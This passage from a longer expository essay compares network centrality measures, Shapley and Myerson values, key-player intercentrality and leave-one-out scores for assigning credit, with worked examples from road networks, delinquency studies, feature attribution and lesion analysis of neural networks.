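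The first network is a street grid with one diagonal road in the middle, which Bhagat-Conway calls Diagon Alley. Because it is a shortcut, it has the highest betweenness in the network, 1,296, but if it closed, drivers would go round the block. In the second network, a single bridge connects an island to the mainland. Its betweenness is slightly lower, at 1,280, though closing it would cut off the island. The third network adds another bridge, which is too long to be on any shortest path. The short bridge still scores 1,280 and the long one scores 0, even though the island now has a second way out.

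The long bridge is a backup, like the second writer in the report-writing team. Betweenness doesn't count a backup that is even slightly longer than the shortest path. Bhagat-Conway argues that degree, eigenvector centrality and measures based on observed traffic generally have similar trouble with alternative routes. I-betweenness, a measure from the 1960s, is based on whether two places have any connection without a given link. It would pick out the lone bridge, but it doesn't distinguish a detour of one block from one of fifty miles.

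Imaginary networks can show that betweenness and resilience may not match, but not how often this happens. Bhagat-Conway acknowledges that studies of real networks have had mixed results. The alternative is to delete links in a simulation and see which journeys fail or take longer. This requires specifying which journeys people want to make and what counts as a failure, so the calculation then includes an outcome.

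### What a link stands for

The links discussed so far could all carry traffic, but in many networks they can't, and the same formula then produces a number with a different meaning.

If a link records messages sent, a person's degree is the number of people they exchanged messages with. When links have a direction, we can count the people who wrote to them separately from the people they wrote to. A network drawn from the channels that designers open between AI agents will include a link between two agents even if neither ever uses it. A message log shows that a message was sent, but not whether it changed anything.

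A link may instead be a friendship that someone reported in a survey. If each person names their friends, the number of people who name you and the number you name are different scores, and the second depends partly on how readily you call someone a friend. Bringmann and colleagues add that having many friends is hard to describe as a flow, because nothing literally passes along a friendship. The kind of relation the survey asked about also matters, since a person with many links is well placed in a network of trust but probably not in a network of quarrels.

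Centrality scores also depend on who is included in the map. If the survey of the five colleagues had left out T, perhaps because T works from home, S's betweenness would have been 0 instead of 3, even though S's work would have been the same.

The meaning of a centrality measure changes most when the links are statistical estimates. In psychologists' networks of symptoms, a link is usually a partial correlation, which controls for the other symptoms. To calculate closeness and betweenness, researchers convert each link to a distance by dividing 1 by its strength. Bringmann and colleagues give an example in which two symptoms have a direct link of 0.11, for a distance of 9.1. Their links to a third symptom are 0.4 and 0.16, so the distance through that symptom is 2.5 + 6.25 = 8.75, which makes this route the "shortest path" between the two. But it is unclear what could be taking this path,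 since nothing travels along a correlation.

Negative correlations are also a problem, because distances can't be negative. The usual solution is to ignore the sign, so a symptom that is negatively correlated with all the others can score as high as one that is positively correlated with them.

Even degree, which doesn't depend on paths, can mislead a clinician about which symptom to treat. Bringmann and colleagues describe a network of three symptoms in which one is the most central by degree, closeness and betweenness. That could happen because the other two both cause it. Suppose that worry and back pain each keep a patient awake. Insomnia would then have strong links to both, but in this example a sleeping pill would not relieve the worry or the pain.

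## Can one score take account of both the network and the coalitions?

Centrality measures leave out what the team produces. The Shapley value includes it but doesn't account for who can talk to whom. Combining both in one score requires a value function that depends on the network. Game theorists and economists have built such functions in quite different ways.

### The Myerson value

The game theorist Roger Myerson, in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977), started from an ordinary table of coalition worths and let the network decide who can work together. Two members of a coalition can cooperate if a chain of links joins them without passing through anyone outside it. If the network splits a coalition into separate parts, its worth is the sum of what the parts are worth:

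w(S) = Σ v(T), summed over the connected parts T of S

The Myerson value is the Shapley value calculated from w instead of v.

Suppose that in the report-writing team, A writes the first half of every report and B writes the second. Half a report is worth nothing, and a whole one is worth 60 without C's review and 90 with it. The ordinary Shapley values are 40 for each writer and 10 for C. But on the network A–C–B, the writers can't combine their halves without C, so the team produces nothing of value unless all three take part, and each member's Myerson value is 30. C's score triples because C is now the only link between the writers as well as the reviewer, which seems a sensible way to take account of the network.

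The method does much worse with the original team, in which either writer can produce the whole draft. The network splits only one coalition, A and B. Each writer is worth 60 alone, so w counts the same draft twice and gives the pair 120 points instead of 60. When C joins a single writer, the total rises by 30, as before. When C joins both writers, the draft is counted only once, so the total falls from 120 to 90 despite the reviews. These gains and losses cancel out, leaving C with no credit for the reviews. The Myerson values are 45, 45 and 0, compared with Shapley values of 35, 35 and 20.

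If A and B start to chat, they become a connected pair worth 60, and the scores go back to 35, 35 and 20. The chat moves 20 points from the reviewer to the writers, even if it doesn't improve any of the reports.

The Myerson value depends on the assumption that the results of a coalition's disconnected parts add up. That is reasonable for two firms that each earn their own profits, but wrong for two programs that both solve the same problem. This matters because some researchers now rank the agents in AI teams by Myerson value. For the report-writing team, a better rule would be that a split coalition is worth as much as its best part. The two writers together are then worth 60, and the network makes no difference to the scores.

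*Allocation Rules for Network Games* (Jackson, 2003) sets out the two conditions that lead to Myerson's method. The members of each connected part must share exactly what that part is worth. And if two members add or cut a link between them, their shares must change by the same amount, which Myerson called fairness. If we cut the link between A and C, A keeps 60 alone, while B and C share 90, with 75 going to B and 15 to C. Restoring the link lowers A's and C's shares by 15 points each, so the fairness condition holds, but it is odd that they lose by working together.

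Myerson proved that his method is stable for superadditive games, meaning that two members never lose by linking up. MIT OpenCourseWare defines this wide class as games where two groups with no members in common are never worth less together than apart. The report-writing example isn't superadditive, because the writers are worth 60 each but only 60 together.

Jackson raises a different objection, that the method takes the network as fixed. Suppose three people stand in a chain and produce one unit of value, and any other way of linking two or more of them would also have produced one unit. The person in the middle gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each, though any of them could have stood in the middle. The shares would be the same if the middle person were indispensable, because the calculation uses only what is left of the existing network when people are missing, not the other networks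 the three might have formed.

### Counting whom a group can reach

If nobody has a table of worths, one option is to derive it from the network. Michalak, Aadithya and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality*, explain why the usual centrality measures, which score nodes one at a time, can miss what a group does. In their example, three people form the only connections between two halves of a network. Vaccinating only one of them won't stop a disease from crossing, but vaccinating all three will.

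The simplest value function they study, which Suri and Narahari proposed in 2008, sets v(S) to the number of nodes that are in S or directly linked to a member of S. This could be the number of people who hear some news if S hears it first and everyone in S tells their contacts. The Shapley value of a node in this game is a centrality score, and there is a short formula for it:

φᵢ = Σ 1/(1 + dⱼ), summed over node i and its neighbours j

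where dⱼ is the number of links j has. To see why, consider who gets the credit for reaching j when nodes join in random order. It goes to whichever of j and j's neighbours joins first. There are 1 + dⱼ of them, and each is equally likely to be first.

In the network of five colleagues, P, Q and R all talk to one another, R talks to S, and S is T's only contact. R's score is 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1.25, S gets 1.08, P and Q get 0.92 each, and T gets 0.83. These add up to 5, the number of people the full team reaches, so the scores again divide a result among the members. P and S have two contacts each, but S scores higher because this measure favours contacts whom few others know, such as T. Eigenvector centrality, which favours well-connected contacts, ranks P above S.

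The formula also avoids the long computation that Shapley values usually require. Michalak and colleagues applied it to a map of the power grid in the western United States and computed exact scores about 1,600 times faster than sampling produced estimates with a 10 per cent margin of error.

The advantage over ordinary centrality is that the outcome is now explicit. Someone can object that reaching people isn't what matters, or can give news to a few groups and count who hears it. The outcome is still an assumption, though, and the scores can be very sensitive to it. In another of the games that Michalak and colleagues study, a person outside the group is influenced only if at least k of their contacts are in it. With k = 2, the ranking of the five colleagues changes completely:

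| Node | Links | Score if one contact is enough | Score if it takes two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 2 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Q | 2 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| R | 3 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| S | 2 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| T | 1 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

T goes from last place to first. With only one contact, T can never be influenced from outside, so a group includes T only if T joins it. S, whose main advantage was access to T, drops from second place to last. A rumour may need one contact to spread and a risky new product two, and we can't tell which number applies from a map of who talks to whom.

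Even with the right value function, we can't tell from the scores which group to choose. If one contact is enough, P and T together reach all five colleagues. R and P miss T, although R scores at least as high as P, and P at least as high as T.

### The key player

In these games, people are either reached or not. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, instead model what people choose to do and predict how their behaviour would change if someone left. Their "key player" is the person whose removal would reduce total activity the most. They had in mind settings such as crime, where a planner wants to identify that person.

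Everyone in the model chooses a level of effort, x. In its simplest form, with convenient units, person i's payoff is

uᵢ = xᵢ − ½xᵢ² + a Σ xᵢxⱼ, summed over i's neighbours j

The first two terms mean that effort pays off but gets more and more costly. The last means that i's effort pays better when i's contacts are active too, perhaps because they share know-how, and a is the strength of this influence. The full model also lets everyone's effort reduce everyone else's payoff, as in competition for the same customers. Setting that aside, i's best choice is

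xᵢ = 1 + a Σ xⱼ

In a Nash equilibrium, where everyone makes their best choice given what the others do, each person's effort equals one plus their Katz–Bonacich centrality with discount a. Ballester and colleagues write this sum as bᵢ. This result gives the centrality formula a behavioural meaning, provided that people have payoffs like these and a is small enough to keep their efforts from growing without limit.

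If a is 0.25, R's effort in the network of five is 2.61, P's and Q's are 2.20, S's is 2.03 and T's is 1.51, for a total of 10.55. Without R, P and Q are linked only to each other, as are S and T, and each of the four cuts their effort to 1.33. The total falls by 5.22, to 5.33. Half of the drop is R's own effort, and the other half is the reduction in the others' effort.

There is no need to work out a new equilibrium for every possible removal, because the drop in the total is always

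cᵢ = bᵢ² / mᵢᵢ

which Ballester and colleagues call intercentrality. Here mᵢᵢ is the discounted number of walks that start at i and end at i, including a walk of no steps, which counts as 1. Total effort is the discounted number of all walks in the network, and removing i eliminates the walks that visit i. Each of those has a stretch up to its first arrival at i and a stretch from there on. The later stretches add up to bᵢ. So do all the walks that end at i, but many of these have been to i before, and dividing by mᵢᵢ leaves only first arrivals. For R, mᵢᵢ is 1.304, and 2.61²/1.304 is 5.22.

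Intercentrality is a leave-one-out score: it measures how much total effort falls when an agent is removed. The five colleagues' scores add up to 18.9, far more than their total effort of 10.55. But each score directly predicts the effect of an intervention, removing that colleague, which Shapley values and ordinary centrality scores do not.

The key player isn't always the most active or the most central person. In an example from Ballester and colleagues, one person connects two groups of five, and the members of each group all know one another. The connector has four links, two into each group, and those four contacts have five links each. The contacts have the highest Katz–Bonacich centrality. If a, the strength of people's influence on one another, is 0.1, removing a contact also reduces total effort the most. But if a is 0.2, removing the connector reduces total effort by 41.7, while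 removing a contact reduces it by 40.3. The network is the same in both cases, so we can't identify the key player without also knowing a.

We also can't find the best pair to remove by choosing the key player and then the next one. With a at 0.2, removing the connector and then anyone else leaves a total effort of 35, while removing one of the connector's contacts from each group leaves about 24.

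In *Who is the Key Player?* (2020), Lee, Liu and colleagues applied the model to 173 students at an American school. In a survey from the 1994–95 school year, the students had named their friends and reported how often they smoked, drank, skipped school, lied to their parents and so on. It was hard to estimate how much friends influence each other, because friends may also behave alike due to a confounder, such as a taste for risk that brings them together and gets them into trouble. Lee and colleagues predicted who would be friends from grade, age, sex and race, and used the characteristics of these predicted friends to help separate influence from confounding. They estimated that a one-point increase in a friend's delinquency, on a scale from 0 to 6, raises a student's own by about 0.09 points.

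According to the model, removing the key player would reduce total delinquency by 7.41 per cent. Removing the most active delinquent would reduce it by 1.48 per cent, hardly more than the 1.30 per cent for a student picked at random. No one removed any students, so these numbers depend on the model being right. A more conventional estimate, which took the friendships as given, found no clear influence between friends and led to a quite different ranking of students. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.38. Removing the student at the top of the conventional ranking would have reduced delinquency by 4.36 per cent.

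### When the others form new ties

The intercentrality formula assumes that the remaining people keep the links they had. But if R left the team of five, P might well start talking to S. With that one new link, total effort would fall by 4.01 instead of 5.22, which is no more than if P had left and nobody had made new contacts.

Lee and colleagues consider fixed links reasonable in the short run, but they also estimated how the students made friends. Students were more likely to name someone who had named them, or who was connected to them through a third student, and less likely to add a friend if they already had many. One student's departure could therefore affect friendships among the rest. Lee and colleagues removed each student in turn from a simulation of the school, let the others form and drop friendships, and repeated this 1,000 times per student. The reductions of 7.41, 1.48 and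 1.30 per cent come from these simulations. The ranking was much the same as with fixed links (the correlation was 0.92). This suggests that fixed links were adequate for this school of teenagers, but a gang or a company might replace a missing go-between much more deliberately.

*Spillovers in Criminal Networks* (Lindquist, Patacchini and colleagues, 2024) used Sweden's crime registers to study what happened after real removals. It covered about 108,000 people whom the police suspected of committing crimes together between 2010 and 2012, 679 of whom died during that time. The study compared the survivors' behaviour before and after a death, leaving out deaths from assault. Suspected offences fell by 47 per cent among the dead person's direct partners in crime, by 15 per cent among people two steps away, and by 8 per cent among those three steps away. The survivors didn't fully replace the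 people they had lost, and the average number of co-offenders across these networks fell by 0.9, or 24 per cent.

This supports two parts of the key-player model, since influence did spread along the links and new ties didn't cancel out the loss. But finding the right person may not require the intercentrality formula. Lindquist and colleagues compared degree, eigenvector centrality and criminal activity as predictors of whose death would reduce crime the most, and degree did best. The death of someone with many direct partners reduced total offences more than three times as much as the death of someone with few. They attribute degree's success to weak indirect effects and the small size of most of the networks. Well-connected offenders may also differ from others in ways unrelated to their links, such as experience, and the timing of a death can't rule that out.

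An earlier working paper, *Key Players in Co-Offending Networks* (Lindquist and Zenou, 2014), tested intercentrality itself on Swedish data from 2000 to 2005. In networks whose key player was missing from the later records, crime fell by about as much as the model predicted, and the key player was a slightly better target than the most active offender. But some of those key players had gone to prison, and police who jail one member of a gang are probably pursuing the others too, which could also reduce crime. The 2024 study that replaced this paper uses only deaths.

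## Does a Shapley value say what would happen if a member left?

We can't tell from a Shapley value what would happen if a member left, even if we know the exact worth of every coalition. Three teams of two show this. In the first, A and B want to open a safe with two locks, and each holds the key to one of them. In the second, the safe has one lock, and A and B each have a key that fits it. In the third, A and B build a wall, and each lays half the bricks. An open safe or a finished wall is worth 1.

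| Team | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley value of each | Loss if one leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two locks (both needed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| One lock (either suffices) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Wall (half each) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each member of these teams has a Shapley value of 1/2. But if one member leaves, the first safe stays shut, while the second opens as before. The Shapley value equals what the team loses only for the wall, because each bricklayer adds half a wall whether or not the other turns up.

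### What the average leaves out

A team of n members has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions, each with a worth, and Shapley's formula reduces these worths to n numbers. For a team of ten, it reduces 1,023 worths to ten values, so many different sets of worths give the same Shapley values.

In a team of two, the member with the higher Shapley value is also the one whose departure would lower the score more, because the gap between the Shapley values always equals the gap between the leave-one-out scores. This isn't always true with three members. The effect of a departure depends only on the worth of the full team and the worth of the team without that member, so in a team of three we can change what members achieve alone without changing the effect of any single departure. If we raise A's solo worth by 20 points and lower B's by 20, A's Shapley value rises by 10 and B's falls by 10. With enough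 changes of this kind, any set of leave-one-out scores can go with any set of Shapley values that adds up to the team's result. Fewer combinations are possible in real teams, since a report can't score below zero, but the two measures can still rank members differently. In the report-writing team, the reviewer has the lowest Shapley value but is the only member whose departure would lower the score.

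That team's table is made up of pieces, such as the 60 points for A's draft and the −60 for the redundant second draft. The difference arises because the team loses the whole of every piece whose group includes the departing member, while that member's Shapley value contains only an equal share of each. For A, the whole pieces add up to 60 − 60 + 30 − 30 = 0, and the shares add up to 60 − 30 + 15 − 10 = 35.

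In a team of two, only one piece is shared, and it is called the interaction between the members:

interaction of A and B = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B)

The interaction is +1 for the safe with two locks, −1 for the safe with one lock, and 0 for the wall. Adding half of the interaction to a member's Shapley value gives the loss if that member leaves, which is 1, 0 and 1/2 respectively. Reporting the interaction along with the Shapley values therefore keeps the information that the Shapley values alone leave out.

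In larger teams, the interaction between two members can depend on who else is there. The interaction between the two writers is −60 without the reviewer and −90 with the reviewer, so an index with one number per pair has to average the two. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues point out in *Shapley Residuals* (2021) that two members may not interact at all until a third joins. They propose a different supplement, the Shapley residual, which measures how far a member is from adding the same amount to every coalition.

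One of their examples compares two formulas, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃. All the inputs are 1, and an absent input counts as 0, its average. Both formulas give 3, and every input has a Shapley value of 1 in both. But removing x₂ lowers the first result by 1 and the second by 2. In the second formula, the residual is zero for x₁ but not for x₂ or x₃, which indicates that the Shapley values of x₂ and x₃ depend on an interaction.

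The size of a residual doesn't show which way the interaction goes, though. The size is the same for the safe with two locks as for the safe with one. Calculating residuals also requires knowing the worth of every coalition, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 members.

Kumar and colleagues also show that a Shapley value near zero can result from two large, opposite effects. They trained a model to estimate the probability that an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. In one case, the model's average estimate was 24 per cent with neither input known, 40 per cent with only the light level known, 25 per cent with only the hour known, and 1 per cent with both known. The light reading therefore raised the estimate by 16 points on its own, but lowered it by 24 points when the hour was already known. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −4 points, which makes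 the light seem hardly to matter.

### Who counts as a member

Shapley values also depend on how the analyst divides the team into members. Like the writer who entered a copy of itself, a keyholder to the one-lock safe gains by being copied. Entering A twice raises its total share from 1/2 to 2/3, and entering it ten times raises the share to 10/11, although the safe would open without the copies.

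The same trick lowers A's total if both members are needed. With two locks, A and its copy get 1/6 each, so A's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and B gets 2/3. The essay *Shapley values* gives the same shares in a hiring example. If an employer and the only applicant for a job can produce 100 units of benefit together, each gets 50. If a second, equally good applicant applies, the employer gets 66.7 and the applicants get 16.7 each, including the one who isn't hired.

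Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues derive the general rule in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). In a team of two, A's Shapley value gives equal weight to what A adds alone and what A adds to B. If a perfect copy of B joins, the weights become 1/3 and 2/3, so A's credit changes even though A works exactly as before.

Splitting an organisation into parts can matter just as much. In another example from *Shapley values*, a government vaccinates 30 per cent of a state's 10 million people, and a charity raises this to 35 per cent by sending out reminders. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one agent, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. Either way, 500,000 fewer people would be vaccinated without the reminders. The reminders cost $100,000, so the relevant figure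 for a donor deciding whether to pay for them is 20 cents per additional vaccination. Dividing the cost by the charity's Shapley value instead gives 40 cents or $2.20, depending on how the government is counted.

Copying matters for AI teams because some researchers want to train agents on their Shapley values. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* claims that an agent that duplicates another's work will get almost no credit. This is true of the leave-one-out score, but for the Shapley value it depends on the kind of duplication. An agent that only repeats a colleague's messages has nothing to repeat when the colleague is absent. It adds nothing to any coalition, so its Shapley value is zero. But an agent that can do the colleague's job independently is like the second keyholder, and gets half the credit.

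The paper's method would reward such an agent. To estimate what a smaller team would achieve, it lets the remaining agents write new messages from the point where the missing agent would first have acted, so a capable duplicate can do the missing agent's work. A later step labels individual messages, partly to discourage redundancy, but it only divides an agent's credit among its own messages and doesn't reduce the total. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but if an agent could learn to do a colleague's job, training on this reward might encourage the redundancy that the method is supposed to prevent.

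### Is there a true share to find?

According to Lewontin, when causes interact, they have no separate shares of the result, so even a better formula could not recover each member's real share. He considers it absurd, for example, to ask how much of a plant's height is due to fertiliser and how much to water.

Some invented numbers show what the absurdity consists in. Suppose two plants respond to fertiliser and water as follows:

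| Height in cm | Neither | Fertiliser only | Water only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Plant 2 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Fertiliser adds 10 cm to plant 1 in dry or wet soil, and water adds 20 cm with or without fertiliser. The two effects add up to the 30 cm of extra growth, so it is natural to say that a third of it is due to the fertiliser. For plant 2, fertiliser adds nothing in dry soil and 20 cm in wet soil. The fertiliser's Shapley value is again 10 cm, but fertiliser never makes this plant 10 cm taller. We can still say that plant 2, given both, would have been 20 cm shorter without fertiliser and 40 cm shorter without water. But these differences add up to 60 cm, while the extra growth was only 40 cm, and nothing about the plant determines how to divide that 40 cm between fertiliser and water.

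In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, first published in 1988), Sober discusses a case in which shares do make sense. We can ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity because physics has a separate law for each force. If gravity alone would produce an acceleration of 3 units and electricity 1 unit in the same direction, together they produce 4, and switching off the electricity leaves 3. Genes and environment don't work like this. According to Northcott's *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), it is widely accepted that neither deserves particular credit for a trait in a single individual.

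Biologists responded to this difficulty by dividing up the variation in a trait across a population instead. Lewontin objects that they changed the question almost without noticing. The new shares, such as heritability, depend on which genes and environments are common in that population. Giving everyone the same environment can even increase the variation in a trait, if genetic differences matter more than usual in that environment.

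Lewontin wanted biologists to study the norm of reaction, a table of the trait that results from each combination of genes and environment. In one experiment on fruit flies, temperature affected which genetic variants were most likely to survive as larvae. The table of coalition worths contains the same kind of information about a team, and averaging it into Shapley values loses information, much as averaging the flies' survival across temperatures would.

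Shapley's theorem doesn't refute this argument. His axioms give a rule for dividing a team's income among its members, but they don't show that each member caused a particular share of that income.

### Sharing credit and choosing what to do

*Shapley values* argues for the method by pointing to two problems with leave-one-out scores. In its example of two donors who are both needed for a project, leave-one-out scores count the benefit twice. If Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, leave-one-out scores give neither any credit. Shapley values avoid both problems, which makes them attractive for dividing credit.

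The essay also recommends that people choose their actions by Shapley value, which is a much stronger claim. Suppose twenty people can either join a project worth 100, which needs all of them, or work separately on projects worth 10 each. Someone who assumes that the other nineteen will join sees a choice between adding 100 and adding 10. If they all reason this way, the group gets 100 when it could have had 200. Each person's Shapley value would be 5 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so choosing by Shapley value leads to the better result. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* makes the related argument that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, reason about counterfactuals in a way that discourages cooperation.

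Critics of the essay replied that the Shapley value is a bad guide to action once other people have committed themselves. Suppose one of the two donors, Bob, has irrevocably given his $1,000. The other, Alice, can spend her $1,000 either on completing the project, which produces 15 units of benefit, or on something else that produces 10. Her Shapley value is 7.5 if she completes Bob's project and 10 if she doesn't, but completing it would produce 5 more units of benefit. The critics propose treating Bob's donation as a fixed part of the situation. Alice is then the only player left, and her Shapley value equals the difference she makes.

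The twenty people have a coordination problem, and they can solve it without dividing any credit. If they can decide together, they only need to compare 100 with 200. Otherwise, each has to predict what the others will do, and anyone who expects even one other person to stay out should work separately, because the joint project produces nothing unless all twenty join.

Maximising Shapley values can also reduce the total benefit when nobody has misjudged anyone else. Suppose A is going to open the safe with one lock, and B can either bring the second key or spend the day on another job worth 0.4. Bringing the key adds nothing to the total but gives B a Shapley value of 1/2, so B will choose it over the useful job if B is maximising Shapley value. The essay includes an informal proof that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar also maximise the total benefit, but this case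 is a counterexample if B's two options cost the same.

Another objection is that the Shapley value doesn't reflect how easily people can be replaced. If an operation needs a surgeon and a nurse, each gets half the credit. But the hospital can probably find another nurse, whereas it may have to postpone the operation if the surgeon falls ill. One suggested fix is to add a second nurse to the list of players, which gives the surgeon two thirds of the credit and each nurse one sixth. This reflects the shortage of surgeons, but it also credits a nurse who took no part in the operation. It would be simpler for the hospital manager to ask what would happen to the operation if the first nurse called in sick, allowing for whoever would take over.

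### From the inputs of a model to the members of a team

The most detailed criticism of Shapley values comes from research on explaining machine-learning predictions. SHAP, a popular method, treats a model's input features as the players. The worth of a coalition is the model's average prediction when only the features in that coalition have known values. People then use the features' Shapley values to decide which feature to change.

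Kumar and colleagues give a simple example of a misleading Shapley value. Suppose a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies between people, and the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 has the maximum score of 2, and the Shapley value of x is also 2. This positive value could lead them to raise x further, but any change would lower their score. For a model that multiplies independent features with averages of zero, the Shapley values are equal whatever the inputs. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature gets 1/2. But raising the 10 by one would add 0.1 to the product, while raising the 0.1 by one would add 10.

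A Shapley value also depends on whether the analyst sets the features or only observes them. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that computes x₁ + 3x₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and averages of 0. If the analyst calculates worths from cases where x₁ and x₂ are nearly always equal, both Shapley values are close to 2, although changing x₂ has three times the effect of changing x₁. For a team, this is like calculating A's worth from reports A happened to work on, nearly always with B, instead of asking A to write one alone.

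*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a feature irrelevant to a particular prediction can have a nonzero Shapley value, while a relevant feature has a value of zero. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general theorem that covers SHAP and any other method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and linear if each feature gets the score it would have alone whenever the model just adds up separate effects of its features.

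Suppose a loan applicant wants to know, using only the scores, whether a higher income would raise or lower her predicted chance of approval. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any rule she uses, the worst-case success rate for models where the prediction rises and the worst-case success rate for models where it falls add up to at most 1, which she could match by tossing a coin. They prove this by constructing two models that behave in opposite ways for applicants like her, then adjusting the predictions for very different applicants until both models give her income the same score.

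The theorem applies only if the feature can take many values, the average includes cases well away from the applicant's, and the class of possible models is flexible enough to include the two constructed in the proof. Neural networks generally meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and for them the scores are reliable. The theorem is also about the worst case, so the scores might work better on ordinary models. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on eight datasets. They found that SHAP predicted how the output would respond to a change in a feature about as well as random guessing. Simpler methods based only on small changes sometimes did better on tables of data, but not on images.

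The results about copies, products and interactions apply directly to teams, since they depend only on the worths of coalitions. The impossibility theorem doesn't carry over directly, because an agent that is either present or absent takes only two values. But changing the solo worths in a team of three or more supports much the same conclusion about departures, since the same Shapley values are compatible with very different leave-one-out scores. The theorem is closer to questions of degree, such as what would happen if A had more time or better tools. For these questions, a team's Shapley values are even less informative than those of a model's features, because the table of coalition worths has no row for an A with better tools.

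Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly, by changing the feature and looking at the new prediction. The equivalent for a team of ten is to run the full team and each of the ten teams with one member missing. That takes 11 coalitions, all of which are among the 1,024 already run by anyone who has calculated exact Shapley values. Even an estimate from random joining orders includes some of the leave-one-out scores, because the last member to join in each order adds exactly that member's score.

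## Does disabling members one at a time find the ones that matter?

Disabling one member at a time shows the effect of losing each member alone, but it can miss members who matter only when others are missing too. In the report-writing team, both writers have leave-one-out scores of zero, so a manager who relied on those scores might dismiss them both and leave the reviewer with nothing to review.

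Brain researchers have long struggled with this problem, since much of what they know about brain regions comes from patients with brain damage. They call the damaged area a lesion, and they use the same word when they switch off part of an artificial neural network, a program made of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Nobody can test every combination of lesions in a person, but this is easy in a program.

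Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis treats the units of a network as members of a team and estimates their Shapley values from a sample of random orders. For each order, researchers silence every unit that comes after the one of interest and measure the network's performance, then silence the unit of interest too and measure again. The average drop in performance over many orders estimates that unit's Shapley value. Silencing the unit alone gives only its leave-one-out score.

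### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and joint lesions in a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The player moves along the bottom of the screen, dodges shots and scores points by shooting aliens. They produced the network by simulated evolution, combining and mutating the best players of each generation to make the next. It had 19 neurons and 51 connections and scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a human player. The network therefore played poorly, but well enough for the effects of lesions to show.

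The researchers silenced a neuron by cutting all its connections. They tested each single lesion in 512 runs of 16 games. For the joint lesions, they sampled 1,000 orderings of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which gave about 70,000 different damaged networks.

When Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced neurons one at a time, silencing either of two input neurons did serious harm, while silencing most others did very little. Silencing neuron 0 was harmless, even though it disabled all 11 of the neuron's connections. But when they cut connections one at a time, cutting the one from neuron 0 to itself did severe harm, more than any other cut.

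Under joint lesions, neuron 0 ranked first among the neurons and its self-connection ranked first among the connections. An input neuron labelled −4 had a large negative value, which the single lesions had not revealed. Its effect came almost entirely from its connection to neuron 0.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action", and it competes with the outputs for moving and shooting. Neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting only the self-connection makes neuron 0 overactive, so the player keeps standing still. If the connection from −4 is also cut, nothing excites neuron 0 any more, so the player recovers.

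| Connection from −4 | Self-connection | Play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| intact | intact | normal |
| intact | cut | freezes |
| cut | intact | normal |
| cut | cut | normal |

In this simplified table, let normal play be worth 1 and freezing 0. The self-connection adds 1 if the connection from −4 is intact and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 1/2. The connection from −4 does harm only when the self-connection is missing, so its Shapley value is −1/2. Its leave-one-out score is 0, because cutting it in the intact network changes nothing. Single lesions therefore find the self-connection but miss the connection whose harm it prevents.

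### When a second lesion helps

Recovery after a second lesion is known as the Sprague effect, after a 1966 study of cats. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs a cat's vision. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) describes how vision can be partly restored by a second lesion to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the other side. One theory is that the first lesion releases a rival region from inhibition and the second removes the rival. Such a rivalry is enough to produce the effect, as it did in the Space Invaders network, where it involved only four neurons and the network could not rewire itself.

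Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. But the single lesion correctly shows that silencing neuron 0 in the intact network has almost no effect. Neuron 0 can rank first only because of what it adds to networks that have already lost other neurons, which could matter to someone who expects a lot of damage.

The stronger argument for joint lesions is that they helped uncover the mechanism, although the Shapley values only identified which connections to examine. Fakhar and Hilgetag worked out how the two connections interact by calculating how much each one's contribution depended on the other, then watching the neurons' activity during a game. They acknowledge that a Shapley value doesn't show what a unit computes. They also describe an experiment by Jonas and Kording, who disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time. Losing certain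 transistors stopped particular games from starting, but those transistors performed simple operations that weren't specific to any game. A Shapley value for each transistor wouldn't reveal those operations either.

### Removing many units

A ranking based on joint lesions should be more useful to someone who plans to remove many units at once. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, tried such a ranking on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 subnetworks called "experts". They ranked the experts by Shapley value on simple tasks such as arithmetic, then removed some of them and gave the model maths word problems for schoolchildren. The intact model solved about 65 per cent of these.

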